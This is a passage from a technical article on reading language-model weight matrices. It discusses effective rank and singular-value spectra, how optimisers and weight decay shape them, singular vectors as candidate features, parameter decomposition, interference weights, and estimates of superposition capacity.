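Other researchers have questioned whether the tails are power laws. In 2022 Thamm, Staats and Rosenow reported that a single tail exponent could not in general describe the large singular values of the networks they studied. The exponent also leaves out the small singular values, which mattered in Pythia's MLPs. In addition, rescaling the neurons of a ReLU network changes its spectra, and hence its exponents, without changing its accuracy on any test. The exponents can therefore predict accuracy only among networks whose training produces comparable weights. That may be enough for comparing models from one family, but it makes a universal ideal exponent less plausible.

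### Does a higher effective rank mean that a layer represents more?

More even singular values may not mean that a layer represents more features. A matrix with more even singular values does pass on more independent directions at a similar strength, but an untrained square matrix already scores about 80% of the maximum for evenness, and it has learned nothing. Experiments that change the training recipe give further reasons for doubt.

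The clearest example of a method that changes the spectrum is spectral weight decay, a modified form of weight decay from Andriianov and colleagues. It more than halved a model's mean effective rank while raising validation loss by 1.10%. Ordinary weight decay doesn't change effective rank on its own, because it shrinks every singular value by the same proportion rather than shrinking the small ones more.

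If effective rank were proportional to the number of features, the model would have lost more than half of its features for that 1.10%. Nobody counted the features, so this is hard to rule out directly. A simpler explanation is that many different spectra allow almost the same predictions, and the training recipe strongly influences which one the network ends up with.

This freedom exists mainly during training. When Andriianov and colleagues fine-tuned a trained 124-million-parameter model to lower its effective rank, it lost considerably more quality than a model trained to the same effective rank from the start. A 500-million-parameter model trained with spectral weight decay could be compressed by a factor of 1.89 with at most 4% more loss, compared with 1.14 after ordinary weight decay. An ordinary model seems to make some use of the directions it has, even though a model trained differently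 could work with fewer.

Using fewer directions can even improve a network's accuracy. Andriianov and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits after replacing 60% of the labels with random ones. Spectral weight decay raised accuracy on correctly labelled test images by up to 17.8 percentage points over ordinary weight decay, and the networks memorised fewer of the wrong labels.

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects the spectrum. Most language models have used AdamW, which scales the change to each weight separately. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each weight matrix as a whole. It keeps a running average of the matrix's gradients and sets all the nonzero singular values of that average to approximately 1, so each update is about equally large in all its directions. As one would expect, this usually produces more even weight spectra. *Can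 Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) finds that the query, key and value matrices of a small language model have higher stable rank when it is trained with Muon than with Adam, a close relative of AdamW. Conversely, *Muonᵖ* (2026) describes a variant that restores some of the differences between the update's singular values, and effective rank falls much faster with this variant than with ordinary Muon.

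*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) argues that this evenness is valuable. It proves that, in a simplified classification problem, Muon produces a higher effective rank than Adam at the same training loss. This also means that the loss doesn't determine the effective rank.

On real tasks, a preference for even spectra seems to help in some settings and not in others. In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), a small language model kept its stable rank and made better predictions under Muon, but lost its stable rank under AdamW. A small image classifier with a matched architecture and training budget kept its stable rank under AdamW and performed better with it. Zhong and colleagues found that Muon maintained a higher effective rank than AdamW in the weights, gradients and activations of another small image model. In their larger experiments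 without further modification, Muon beat AdamW on one architecture, by 74.95% to 74.26%, but trailed ordinary gradient descent on another, by 77.05% to 77.35%.

Effective rank also depends on when one measures it. Some training recipes initialize the matrices that write to the residual stream to zero instead of random values. *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) reports that under AdamW such matrices kept gaining rank through the end of training. The Marchenko–Pastur baseline doesn't apply to them, because they never had a random spectrum. A low effective rank in such a matrix may mean only that training stopped early.

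### The unembedding matrix in 108 small models

Researchers have paid particular attention to the unembedding matrix, which produces the token scores. Small Pythia models, with up to 160 million parameters, get worse at predicting text towards the end of training, a problem known as saturation. Godey et al. (2024) and Diehl Martinez et al. (2024) linked this to the matrix's low effective rank, suggesting that low rank might cause poor performance.

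Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, tested this by training 108 models on 8 to 128 billion tokens, varying the settings one at a time. The models followed the design of OLMo, an open family of language models, and had between 4 and 75 million parameters outside the embeddings.

Models with lower loss tended to have a higher effective rank, but with many exceptions. Among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, effective rank ranged from 40% to 80% of its maximum. Among the smallest models with a loss near 6.5, it ranged from 10% to 80%. Effective rank did not reliably predict how well the models learned to write Python code after fine-tuning, or how much of their original ability they lost.

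In the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, the loss rose late in training, which is called saturation, just as the effective rank dropped sharply. Kulkarni and colleagues built a model with the same configuration, except that its attention and MLP layers ran one after the other instead of in parallel. Neither change occurred in this model. When they trained it on fewer tokens and with smaller batches, its effective rank fell much lower, but its loss still didn't rise. Low effective rank is therefore not enough to cause saturation. The drop in rank and the rise in loss may both result from some other feature of Pythia's training, and Kulkarni and colleagues suspect its parallel layers.

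The settings moved rank and performance in different ways:

| Change in training | Effective rank of the unembedding matrix | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larger batches | Rises | Falls, then rises again |
| Stronger weight decay | Rises | Worse for the smallest models, often better for larger ones |
| Different learning rate | Changes little | Changes a lot |
| Higher learning rate kept at the end | Rises | Worse |
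| More training tokens | Rises | Better |

Kulkarni and colleagues think that in small batches, frequent tokens dominate the gradients and push many rows of the unembedding matrix in similar directions. Larger batches average the gradient over more text at each step. The effect of training tokens is harder to interpret because Kulkarni and colleagues used the same number of steps for every token budget to keep training times manageable. Models that saw more tokens therefore also used larger batches, which alone could account for some of the rise in rank.

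Effective rank was more useful for predicting the damage from quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory. Some of the smallest models trained with weak weight decay had a very low effective rank and a good loss, but performed badly after quantisation. This could be because, when a matrix has a few very large singular values, rounding errors can exceed the small ones. The relation was less consistent for the largest models.

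The study also compared the unembedding matrix with the final activations it receives. The activations had a higher effective rank than the matrix. Their effective rank also varied much less between models and had little relation to the matrix's. This shows why a weight spectrum can't substitute for an activation spectrum. The models were all very small, so it is uncertain how strong these effects are in models of ordinary size.

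### Sudden generalisation and its reversal

The Pythia studies treated a falling effective rank as a bad sign, but research on grokking suggests it is a good one. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples, performs badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly starts to get them right.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) tracked the spectra of a small transformer learning modular addition (addition on a clock face) and a 12-layer network learning to recognise handwritten digits. In both, effective rank fell across the weight matrices as performance on new examples improved. Neither happened without enough weight decay. Yunis also found that effective rank fell in larger networks for images, speech and language, because the largest singular values grew faster than the rest. Networks that had to memorise random labels ended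 up with higher effective rank than networks trained on the true labels.

The random-label result is the hardest to reconcile with using effective rank to count useful features. A network that memorises arbitrary labels has nothing general to learn, yet its weights have a higher effective rank. This may be because memorising many unrelated examples requires many features, each for a single example. If so, effective rank might still track how much a network stores, but a high value would not show that the network had learned anything general.

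Weight decay lowered effective rank in Yunis's experiments but raised it in the unembedding matrices that Kulkarni and colleagues studied. The difference may come from the type of matrix, since gradients from frequent tokens affect the unembedding matrix in a way that has no close parallel in the hidden layers. Andriianov and colleagues also found that embeddings and output heads hardly responded to spectral weight decay. A rule about how weight decay affects rank in one kind of matrix may therefore not hold for another.

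Longer training can undo grokking. In *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a small network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for up to 10 million steps. It performed best on new images after about a million steps and then got worse, while its training accuracy stayed near 100%. To detect this from the weights alone, they randomly shuffled the entries of each weight matrix and looked for singular values above the range expected for a random matrix.

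Shuffling destroys the arrangement of the entries, and with it most learned structure. An outlier that survives must come from the values of the entries, such as a few enormous weights or a nonzero average. In a 200-by-200 matrix whose entries have standard deviation s, the random range ends at about 28s. If the entries also have an average of 0.2s, one singular value rises to about 45s, and shuffling doesn't remove it.

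Such outliers were almost absent while the network memorised and while it generalised, but appeared when its performance on new images began to fall. Prakash and Martin found the same pattern in a transformer learning modular addition and in a GPT-2-style model learning to combine facts. Weight decay reduced both the number of outliers and the decline in accuracy. Some outliers were harmless, and to identify them Prakash and Martin had to remove an outlier, run random inputs through the model and measure how much its outputs changed. They also found outliers in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, but the outliers alone don't show that those models are overfitted.

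### Reading the effective rank of a single layer

Suppose a trained 4,096-by-4,096 query matrix has an effective rank of 2,700. If it started from independent random weights, its effective rank was about 3,297, so training has made its spectrum less even. The number alone doesn't say how. Two very different spectra give roughly this value:

- **A few strong directions:** about 20 singular values are ten times as large as the upper edge of the random range, and the rest still follow the random law.
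- **Many lost directions:** 2,700 singular values are equal, and the remaining 1,396 are zero.

In the first case, the layer responds to every direction in its input, but far more strongly to 20 of them. In the second, it does not respond at all to a third of the dimensions of its input space. Stable rank distinguishes the two cases: it is about 30 in the first and 2,700 in the second. Plotting the whole spectrum against the spectrum expected for random weights would distinguish them even better.

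Comparing the layer with one from another model adds little unless the models share the same shape, initialisation and training recipe. Kulkarni and colleagues recommend comparing such measures only under matched settings and alongside tests of performance. Even then, layers that differ in effective rank may not differ in what they represent, as suggested by the fact that spectral weight decay can reduce effective rank with little loss in performance. Changes within one training run are easier to interpret because the architecture and most of the settings stay fixed. A sudden drop, like the one in Pythia, is a reason to check what else changed at that point.

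The natural next step for the first spectrum is to check whether its 20 strong directions correspond to anything in the text.

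## Are the singular directions of a weight matrix the model's features?

Counting the unusually large singular values of a matrix doesn't show what the corresponding directions do. One way to find out is to translate the directions into words. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a method that Beren Millidge and Sid Black proposed in 2022. It multiplies each of the weight matrix's singular vectors that lie in the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, as if the vector were the model's final activation. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens show which words the direction promotes.

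Millidge and Black tried this on GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model from OpenAI. In one attention head near the output, the leading directions of the value–output product covered different aspects of one theme, such as writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. The first direction usually gave only very common words. Random matrices produced no coherent lists. They also used GPT-3 to label the first 30 directions of the MLP matrices in three sizes of GPT-2. It found a shared theme in about 70 to 80% of the directions, and the share was higher in later layers.

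That percentage is probably too high, because GPT-3 tended to invent themes for meaningless lists. A coherent list is also weak evidence that the model uses the direction as a unit, because the same decomposition gives coherent lists when applied to a table of how often each word occurs in each document, which involves no model. Deleting directions is a better test. When Millidge and Black deleted a direction whose list was about fire, the model's probability of "fire" after a suitable prompt fell more than when they deleted other directions. But deleting one direction rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, apparently because other layers do similar work.

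### Later evidence from attention heads

Other researchers found similar patterns in attention heads. *Traveling Words* (2023) reports that most heads in layer 11 of its model were interpretable, but only one in layer 5 and none in layer 0 were. The method may favour late layers because it describes each direction by the words that direction promotes. A direction in an early layer might mark the second half of a split word for later layers to use, and a list of promoted words would not show this. *Beyond Components* (2025) describes fixed directions within heads that raise the scores of particular tokens, including some directions that favour gendered pronouns.

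A singular vector can also carry more than one feature. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) studies CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and writes each singular vector of a head as a sum of a few concepts plus an unexplained remainder. A vector that can only be written with several concepts is a mixture of features.

A singular direction's sign also matters. Reversing both the input and output vectors of a singular pair leaves the matrix unchanged, so neither sign is more correct. Millidge and Black found a direction with words about fire at one end and ice at the other, like the two opposite features sharing one dimension in the earlier example. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) therefore treats the two signs as separate candidate features, which gives up to 2r candidates for a matrix of rank r.

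Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, asked why singular vectors should match features. They added an attention head to the toy model of Elhage and colleagues and trained it to attend whenever one chosen feature was in the query token and another was in the key token. With 20 features in 10 dimensions, the head's query–key product had a single large singular value, whose two singular vectors pointed along the two chosen features. Adding the head also changed the features' directions. Without it, all 20 formed opposite pairs, but with it, the chosen two became perpendicular to all the others.

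Their main theorem gives the singular vector exactly in this one-pair case. If f is the direction of the chosen feature and S is the frame operator of all the features that can occur in the query token, the singular vector is proportional to

S⁻¹f.

When the features form a tight frame, S is a multiple of the identity and the singular vector points exactly along f. Otherwise, the two directions can differ. For example, suppose the query token can contain only f and one other feature, with directions 60° apart. The singular vector is then perpendicular to the other feature, which keeps that feature from triggering the head, and is 30° away from f. The head's weights therefore contain the best vector for reading the feature, which need not be the feature's own direction.

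Singular vectors still matched features when Franco and colleagues made the task harder. In a model with 100 features and 50 dimensions, the head had to detect 20 pairs of features, and all 20 aligned with singular vectors. In another experiment, they fixed the feature directions and made them about as unevenly spread as sparse-autoencoder directions in GPT-2. The average cosine between singular vectors and features stayed above 0.75. When a head had to detect more features than it had dimensions, some features shared singular vectors, but most singular vectors still matched a feature.

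The features of real models are unknown, so Franco and colleagues tested a prediction: if each singular pair detects one pair of features, only a few singular pairs should account for a head's preference for a particular token. They tested heads in Pythia-160M that earlier work had linked to the simple task of working out who receives an object in a sentence. Typically, one to four singular pairs were enough to account for the preference. Randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the same singular values removed this sparsity, so a few large singular values can't explain it. The largest contributions often came from pairs with some of the smallest singular values, so examining only the largest singular values can miss the directions a head uses.

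This is reasonably good evidence that singular vectors are special directions for these heads, but weaker evidence that each one is a single feature. A direction that mixes two features would pass the same test if the two always occurred together in the prompts.

The toy model also has only one head, and its features can move to fit that head. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 1,024 heads, each with 128 singular pairs, which gives 131,072 query-side directions in a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. The directions within each head are perpendicular, but directions from different heads can't all be perpendicular to one another. A whole model can therefore have many more singular vectors than its residual stream has dimensions, although a single matrix can't.

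### Low-rank structure in bilinear MLPs

The nonlinear function between an MLP's two matrices makes it harder to analyse from its weights. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by changing the architecture. A bilinear MLP multiplies the activation by two different matrices and multiplies the two results entry by entry. It resembles the MLP in Llama without the nonlinear function, and performs only slightly worse.

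Every output of such a layer is a weighted sum of products of two input entries. For any chosen output direction, we can collect these weights in a symmetric matrix Q, whose eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … are perpendicular. The output for an activation x is then

xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

Pearce and colleagues took the output directions from sparse autoencoders and tested how many terms it takes to approximate each feature's activation. In three small language models, the largest term alone had an average correlation of about 0.65 with the actual activation on inputs where the feature was active. With two terms, the correlation was above 0.75 for most features.

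One of their examples shows why low rank doesn't make the eigenvectors features. A feature in a six-layer model detects negation. It needs both a feature that predicts negative words and a word such as "not", and it then promotes positive words. Suppose an output feature multiplies the strengths of two inputs with perpendicular directions s and n. Then

(s · x)(n · x) = ½(p · x)² − ½(q · x)²,

where p = (s + n)/√2 and q = (s − n)/√2. The eigenvectors are p and q, and each is an equal mixture of the two input features. The negation feature fits this pattern. Its Q has two outlying eigenvalues of nearly equal size and opposite sign, 0.62 and −0.66.

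Each output feature has its own Q, and eigenvectors of different Qs need not be perpendicular to each other, so the method can return more directions in total than the layer has dimensions. But it requires known output features, which in language models come from recorded activations. Pearce and colleagues warn that when Q has high rank, forcing its eigenvectors to be perpendicular may make them harder to interpret.

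### Three features at 120 degrees

The singular vectors of a weight matrix cannot be a set of overlapping features, because a matrix has no more singular directions than its rank and those directions must be perpendicular. Either constraint is enough to rule this out, even in the toy case where the columns of the matrix are the feature directions.

Take three unit features at 120° in a plane. Their feature matrix has two equal singular values of 1.22, so any two perpendicular directions in the plane are valid singular directions, and a computer will return an arbitrary pair. Suppose it happens to return the horizontal and vertical axes, with feature 1 lying along the horizontal. The decomposition then splits the matrix into two rank-one parts:

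| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole matrix | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, −0.87) |
| Horizontal part | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0) | (−0.5, 0) |
| Vertical part | (0, 0) | (0, 0.87) | (0, −0.87) |

This is the best possible case, because the horizontal singular direction matches feature 1 exactly. The vertical direction is 30° from feature 2 and 30° from the reverse of feature 3. Features 2 and 3 also have components along the horizontal direction, so deleting it removes feature 1 and leaves the other two pointing in exactly opposite directions.

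The result is also unstable. Making feature 1 slightly longer would keep the singular directions as they are in the table, but making feature 2 slightly longer instead would rotate both by 120°. Any matrix with nearly equal singular values has this problem, because a small change in its weights can mix the corresponding directions.

Singular directions are perpendicular to each other, so they can fail to match the features even when there are no more features than dimensions. In the earlier example of two unit features 60° apart, neither feature is a singular direction.

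We can avoid both problems by splitting the three-feature matrix into its columns. Each part sends one feature to its own vector and the other two to zero. The first part, for example, sends feature 1 to (1, 0) and features 2 and 3 to zero. The three parts each have rank 1, and they add up to a matrix of rank 2. An input with one active feature uses only one of these parts, whereas in the singular value decomposition above, feature 2 or feature 3 alone uses both components.

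### Splitting weights into more parts than the rank

Parameter decomposition searches for such a split in matrices whose columns are not features. There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as a sum of rank-one parts, so the method looks for one in which the network needs few parts on any input. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, train the parts as follows:

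1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts, with more parts than the rank if desired. A first penalty keeps their sum close to the original matrix.
2. For every input, predict each part's causal importance, a number between 0 and 1. A small network for each part makes this prediction from the inner product of the activation with the part's input direction.
3. Multiply each part by a random number between its importance and 1. A part with importance 1 stays as it is, while a part with importance 0 may shrink by any amount.
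4. Run the network with these altered matrices and penalise any change in its output. A further penalty does the same with only one layer altered at a time, which makes training less noisy.
5. Penalise importance itself, so that the method marks as many parts as possible as unimportant.

The random multipliers prevent the method from succeeding by learning a specialised part for each kind of input and using only one at a time. It could do this if it removed every unimportant part completely, but the multipliers leave the other specialised parts partly on, which spoils the output.

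Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on the toy model with five features in two dimensions. They allowed 20 parts, but only five kept noticeable weights, and these matched the five feature directions with an average cosine of 1.000. The method recovered 40 features in 10 dimensions equally well. A method based on singular vectors alone could not have recovered all the features in either case.

They then inserted an identity matrix into the middle of the five-feature model. All five features pass through this matrix, but the method split it into only two parts, both needed on almost every input. This is correct because the matrix does the same thing to every feature. The number of parts therefore counts the separate operations in a matrix, and this number may be much smaller than the number of features passing through it.

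A third toy model had to compute 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. The method split the MLP's input matrix, whose rank is at most 50, into 100 parts, one per function. It split the output matrix into 50 parts that were active together regardless of the input. With a stronger penalty on importance, it split the output matrix into roughly 100 parts instead. Bushnaq and colleagues could recognise this as a mistake because they knew how the toy model worked. In a language model, it would be much harder to tell which penalty gives the right count.

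### Parameter decomposition in a language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied an improved version of the method to a complete language model with four layers, a residual stream of 768 dimensions and 67 million parameters. The new version uses adversarial multipliers as well as random ones. An optimiser searches for the multipliers that change the model's output most, and training then adjusts the parts so that these multipliers change it less. Another penalty discourages parts that are important on many inputs, since such parts may combine several unrelated operations.

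The researchers split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 parts. Only 9,972 of these were ever important to a meaningful degree, and an average token used 205. How well the parts reproduce the model depends on what happens to the unimportant ones:

| Parts kept | Prediction loss |
| --- | --- |
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 |
| Unimportant parts weakened at random | 2.84 |
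| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training. The parts marked as important therefore reproduce much of what the model does but miss most of what it learned late in training. The parts marked as unimportant still have some effect on the predictions. When an adversary took 20 steps to choose the multipliers, the predictions moved moderately far from the original (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.83). With 160 steps, the divergence rose to 25. The researchers argue that complete robustness to such attacks would not be desirable.

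The number of parts active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 across an eightfold range in the number of parts available. The researchers compared this with transcoders, sparse dictionary models that predict an MLP's output from its input. The number of active transcoder features grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

On the whole, the limit on the number of singular directions seems less of a problem here than in the toy models. The 24 matrices have a maximum rank of 768 each, or 18,432 in total, which is well above the total of 9,972 parts. In the second layer, the query, key, value and attention-output matrices had only 15, 48, 226 and 97 important parts, though some individual MLP matrices may have had more than 768. Singular directions must also be perpendicular, which remains a problem because the learned parts can overlap.

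Many of the parts are easy to interpret. One query part responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and one key part responds to the word "it". Attention to the previous token depends on a single query part and a single key part, both of which spread across several heads. Decomposing each head separately into singular vectors would have divided this operation among those heads.

The number of parts can still be too low. The researchers noticed that some parts seemed to have two unrelated functions, depending on whether the activation pointed along or against the part's input direction. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) gives a simple case in which two features lie in opposite directions along one dimension, so a single weight of 2 doubles both. It is unclear whether that weight should count as one operation or two.

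*Linkpost interpreting language model parameters* describes the approach as more or less ready for models that people care about. Nobody has yet shown this publicly on a large model, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model is about 120 times as large as the 67-million-parameter model used in that work. In a small but encouraging outside test, the hackathon project *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, fine-tuning the same 67-million-parameter model worked better when the author restricted it to the one part whose label mentioned only German.

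### Interference weights

Even with a perfect list of features, the connections between them would be hard to read from the weights. Suppose a weight matrix W connects two sets of features. If fᵢ is the direction of an input feature and gⱼ is the read vector of an output feature, the strength of their connection is

gⱼᵀWfᵢ.

This number is called a virtual weight, because the model doesn't store it separately. The virtual weights form a table whose rank can't exceed the rank of W. With a million features on each side and a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, 16.8 million stored weights determine 10¹² entries, or about 60,000 entries for each stored weight. Training can't set these entries independently, so many are by-products of the useful ones. Researchers call these by-products interference weights.

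The three features at 120° show how they arise. A layer that only has to pass the features on should connect each feature to itself with a weight of 1 and to the others with a weight of 0. That ideal table has rank 3. If the features pass through the plane and the layer reads each along its own direction, the table instead becomes

| | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
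| To 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| To 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

This table has rank 2. Setting the six unwanted entries to zero would raise its rank to 3, which is impossible in two dimensions. A low-rank table can therefore come from a simple set of intended connections that would have full rank in a wide enough layer, and the table's spectrum doesn't show which entries are intended.

Olah and colleagues studied the same effect with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They describe two ways to define interference. One is to compare each entry with its value in an ideal table without superposition. The other is to remove an entry and check whether the loss rises, which would mean the entry was useful. When they trained a second model from a different random start, the useful entries were positive in both models, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. This suggests a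 way to identify interference, but in a more realistic toy model the useful and interference entries overlapped in size, so no size cut-off could separate them. They also tried scores that take less compute, such as how often an entry has any effect. They present all these results as preliminary.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) reports interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million parameters. Turner, Wu and Batson used a transcoder to find features in the model's MLP, then wrote out all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and output scores. The direct weights from input tokens to output scores are especially informative because both ends are known tokens, so mistakes in finding features can't affect them.

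For the token "IN", the largest of these direct weights promotes "utions" as the next token. That continuation never occurs in the training text, so any effect the weight has makes the predictions worse. In "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model still predicts the final "E" because the connections through the attention layer and MLP outweigh the direct one.

Turner and colleagues measured two properties of each virtual weight. Its helpfulness is the average rise in loss when they remove it, which is negative for a harmful weight. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how far the model's predicted probabilities would move without it, whether for better or worse. For a weight that contributes an amount a to the score of each token, this is

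effectiveness = ½ × average over the text of Var(a),

where the variance is taken over tokens, using the model's predicted probabilities. A weight that raises every score equally has zero effectiveness because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The size of a virtual weight did not reliably predict either property. The largest weights of a feature for Chinese text were helpful and easy to understand. A feature for the ends of French words had its largest weights on Arabic script, and these were ineffective and harmful. A third feature responded to line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive inputs came from token positions. These had little effect on when the feature was active because the attention layer supplied nearly opposite inputs.

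Effectiveness worked better. Almost all of the most effective virtual weights were helpful, although helpful and harmful ones were mixed at moderate effectiveness. Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07.

The remaining weights were still far from a readable description of the model. Even 15% of the virtual weights is about 50 million numbers, 17 times as many as the original model has. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights had a positive average helpfulness, although 2.4% of all weights would account for 90% of the total benefit. Measuring helpfulness for every weight required too much computation, even in this tiny model. Turner and colleagues suspect that the units themselves are the problem and that better scores won't help much. The same computation might need far fewer connections if its units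 were parts of speech or languages instead of individual tokens.

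## How can superposition be measured when the features are unknown?

Researchers can count the operations a weight matrix performs by splitting it into parts, but there may be far fewer operations than features passing through the matrix. Measuring superposition requires a substitute for the unknown list of features. Some researchers use tokens, because every token has a vector in the weights. Others train a sparse autoencoder and count the dictionary entries it uses.

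### Token vectors and scaling laws

As language models get larger, their prediction loss falls roughly as a power of their size, a pattern called a scaling law. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) argues that superposition is one of the main causes of this pattern.

They use the ReLU toy model of Elhage and colleagues, with some features more frequent than others, and control the amount of superposition with weight decay. Under positive weight decay, the model keeps a feature's direction only if it reduces the loss enough to offset the decay. Negative weight decay pulls the length of every direction towards 1, so the model keeps rare features too. With 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions, models with strong decay represented about as many features as they had dimensions, while those with weak or negative decay represented nearly all 1,000.

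Loss depends on width differently in these two cases. Without superposition, the model ideally represents the m most frequent features perfectly and ignores the rest, so its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls as

1/m^(α − 1).

At α = 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13%.

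With strong superposition, the loss comes from interference. Suppose only feature j is active, at strength 1. The model's output for feature i is then roughly fᵢ · fⱼ instead of 0, so the squared error is the squared overlap of the two directions. For directions spread evenly over m dimensions, this averages about 1/m, so doubling the width halves the loss, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. In models with 10,240 features, Liu and colleagues measured exponents of 1.01 when feature frequencies fell exponentially, 1.0 when they fell as a power law and 0.89 when they fell linearly. They have no exact solution for the trained weights, and the rule fails when frequencies are very uneven. The exponent then rises towards 2(α − 1), apparently because frequent features end up with much smaller overlaps than rare ones.

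To compare this with real models, they treated tokens as features and the rows of the unembedding matrix as feature directions. They evaluated four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They modeled the loss as a power of the width m plus a separate constant for each combination of model family and test dataset. The loss above that constant fell with width with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, and published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models imply 0.88 ± 0.06. Every token's row had a nonzero length, and the vocabularies were many times larger than the widths, so they concluded that the models are in strong superposition. The mean squared overlap of the rows also fell roughly as 1/m, although the data were noisy.

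An untrained unembedding matrix would pass the same geometric tests, because its random rows all have nonzero length and their mean squared overlap is 1/m. The mean squared overlap is also a summary of the spectrum. By the earlier identity for unit directions, when tokens greatly outnumber dimensions, it is about 1 divided by the participation ratio of the token vectors rescaled to length 1. A value near 1/m therefore means only that the vectors spread evenly over the dimensions, and fifty thousand tokens would give almost the same value as five million.

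Another problem with the comparison is that the rows of an unembedding matrix are read vectors, meaning the model takes their inner products with the final activation. The toy model uses the same matrix to write and read features, but a language model doesn't have to. In the earlier construction with two added dimensions, feature directions can be almost parallel while their read vectors still work well.

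The loss exponent is harder to dismiss, because untrained models don't get better with width. But other theories also predict a loss proportional to 1/m. Liu and colleagues cite one in which many parameters do the same job with independent noise, so averaging over more of them reduces the error. Wider models are usually deeper too, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that depth may account for a similar share of the loss. Shi and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by checking whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers vary the width or the feature statistics.

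The theory also predicts that width will stop limiting the loss once a layer has one dimension per feature. If tokens were the only features, this would happen when the width reached the vocabulary size. If the power law continued beyond that point, that would suggest the model has more features than tokens. Current models are much narrower than this. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, for example, has 31 tokens for each dimension.

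### A tolerance estimated from embeddings

The earlier capacity formulas depend on a tolerance for overlap but don't specify its value. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, tries to estimate it from the embedding matrix.

The procedure starts by computing the cosine similarity of every pair of tokens. In many models these values cluster near zero, with a longer tail on the right that contains pairs of related tokens such as "cat" and "cats". Guha takes the mean plus two standard deviations as the boundary between incidental and meaningful similarity, and treats it as the model's tolerance, ε.

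Of the 45 models in the study, 31 have a tolerance below 0.1 and the other 14 have a tolerance above 0.2. The high-tolerance models are mostly narrow, and the average similarity of their tokens is well above zero. Nearly all of them use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, but so do a few low-tolerance models. Guha estimates capacities only for the low-tolerance models, because the embeddings of the others are not close to perpendicular.

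Llama 2 7B, for example, has a width m of 4,096, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a tolerance ε of 0.0645. With these values, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss bound exp(mε²/8) allows only about 8 directions. To check whether the 8 in the formula was too conservative, Guha generated sets of random directions, recorded the largest overlap in the best of 1,000 tries, and fitted a new constant of 3.03. Using 3.03 instead raises the limit to 277 directions, still far below the 32,000 tokens.

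Guha concludes that training packs vectors much more tightly than chance would. To imitate this, the study used gradient descent to arrange up to 32,000 vectors so that their largest overlap was as small as possible. The results fit the formula

number of directions ≤ m × exp(mε²/1.293).

A more flexible version with four fitted constants gives about 40 million directions for Llama 2 7B. Tokens and all other features would have to share these directions.

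### The same gap in random vectors

The lemma limits the overlap of every pair, and Guha fitted the new constants to the largest overlap in each set. Many pairs exceed the cut-off of the mean plus two standard deviations. If the similarities follow a normal distribution, 2.3% of pairs do, which for 32,000 tokens is about 12 million of 512 million pairs.

We can find out how much of the gap this explains by applying the same procedure to random vectors. In m dimensions their similarities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√m. The cut-off is therefore 2/√m, and mε² is always 4. The formulas then give:

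| Formula | Llama 2 7B (ε = 0.0645) | Random vectors of the same width (ε = 0.031) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| exp(mε²/8) | 8 | 2 |
| exp(mε²/3.03) | 277 | 4 |
| m × exp(mε²/1.293) | 2.2 billion | 90,000 |
| Version with four constants | 40 million | 86,000 |

The numbers in the last column are the same whether the matrix has 32,000 random rows or ten million. The lemma is suited to random vectors, yet its estimate falls even further short of their true number than it does for Llama's tokens. The mismatch between the lemma and the cut-off is therefore enough to explain the whole gap, so the gap is not evidence that training packs tokens tightly.

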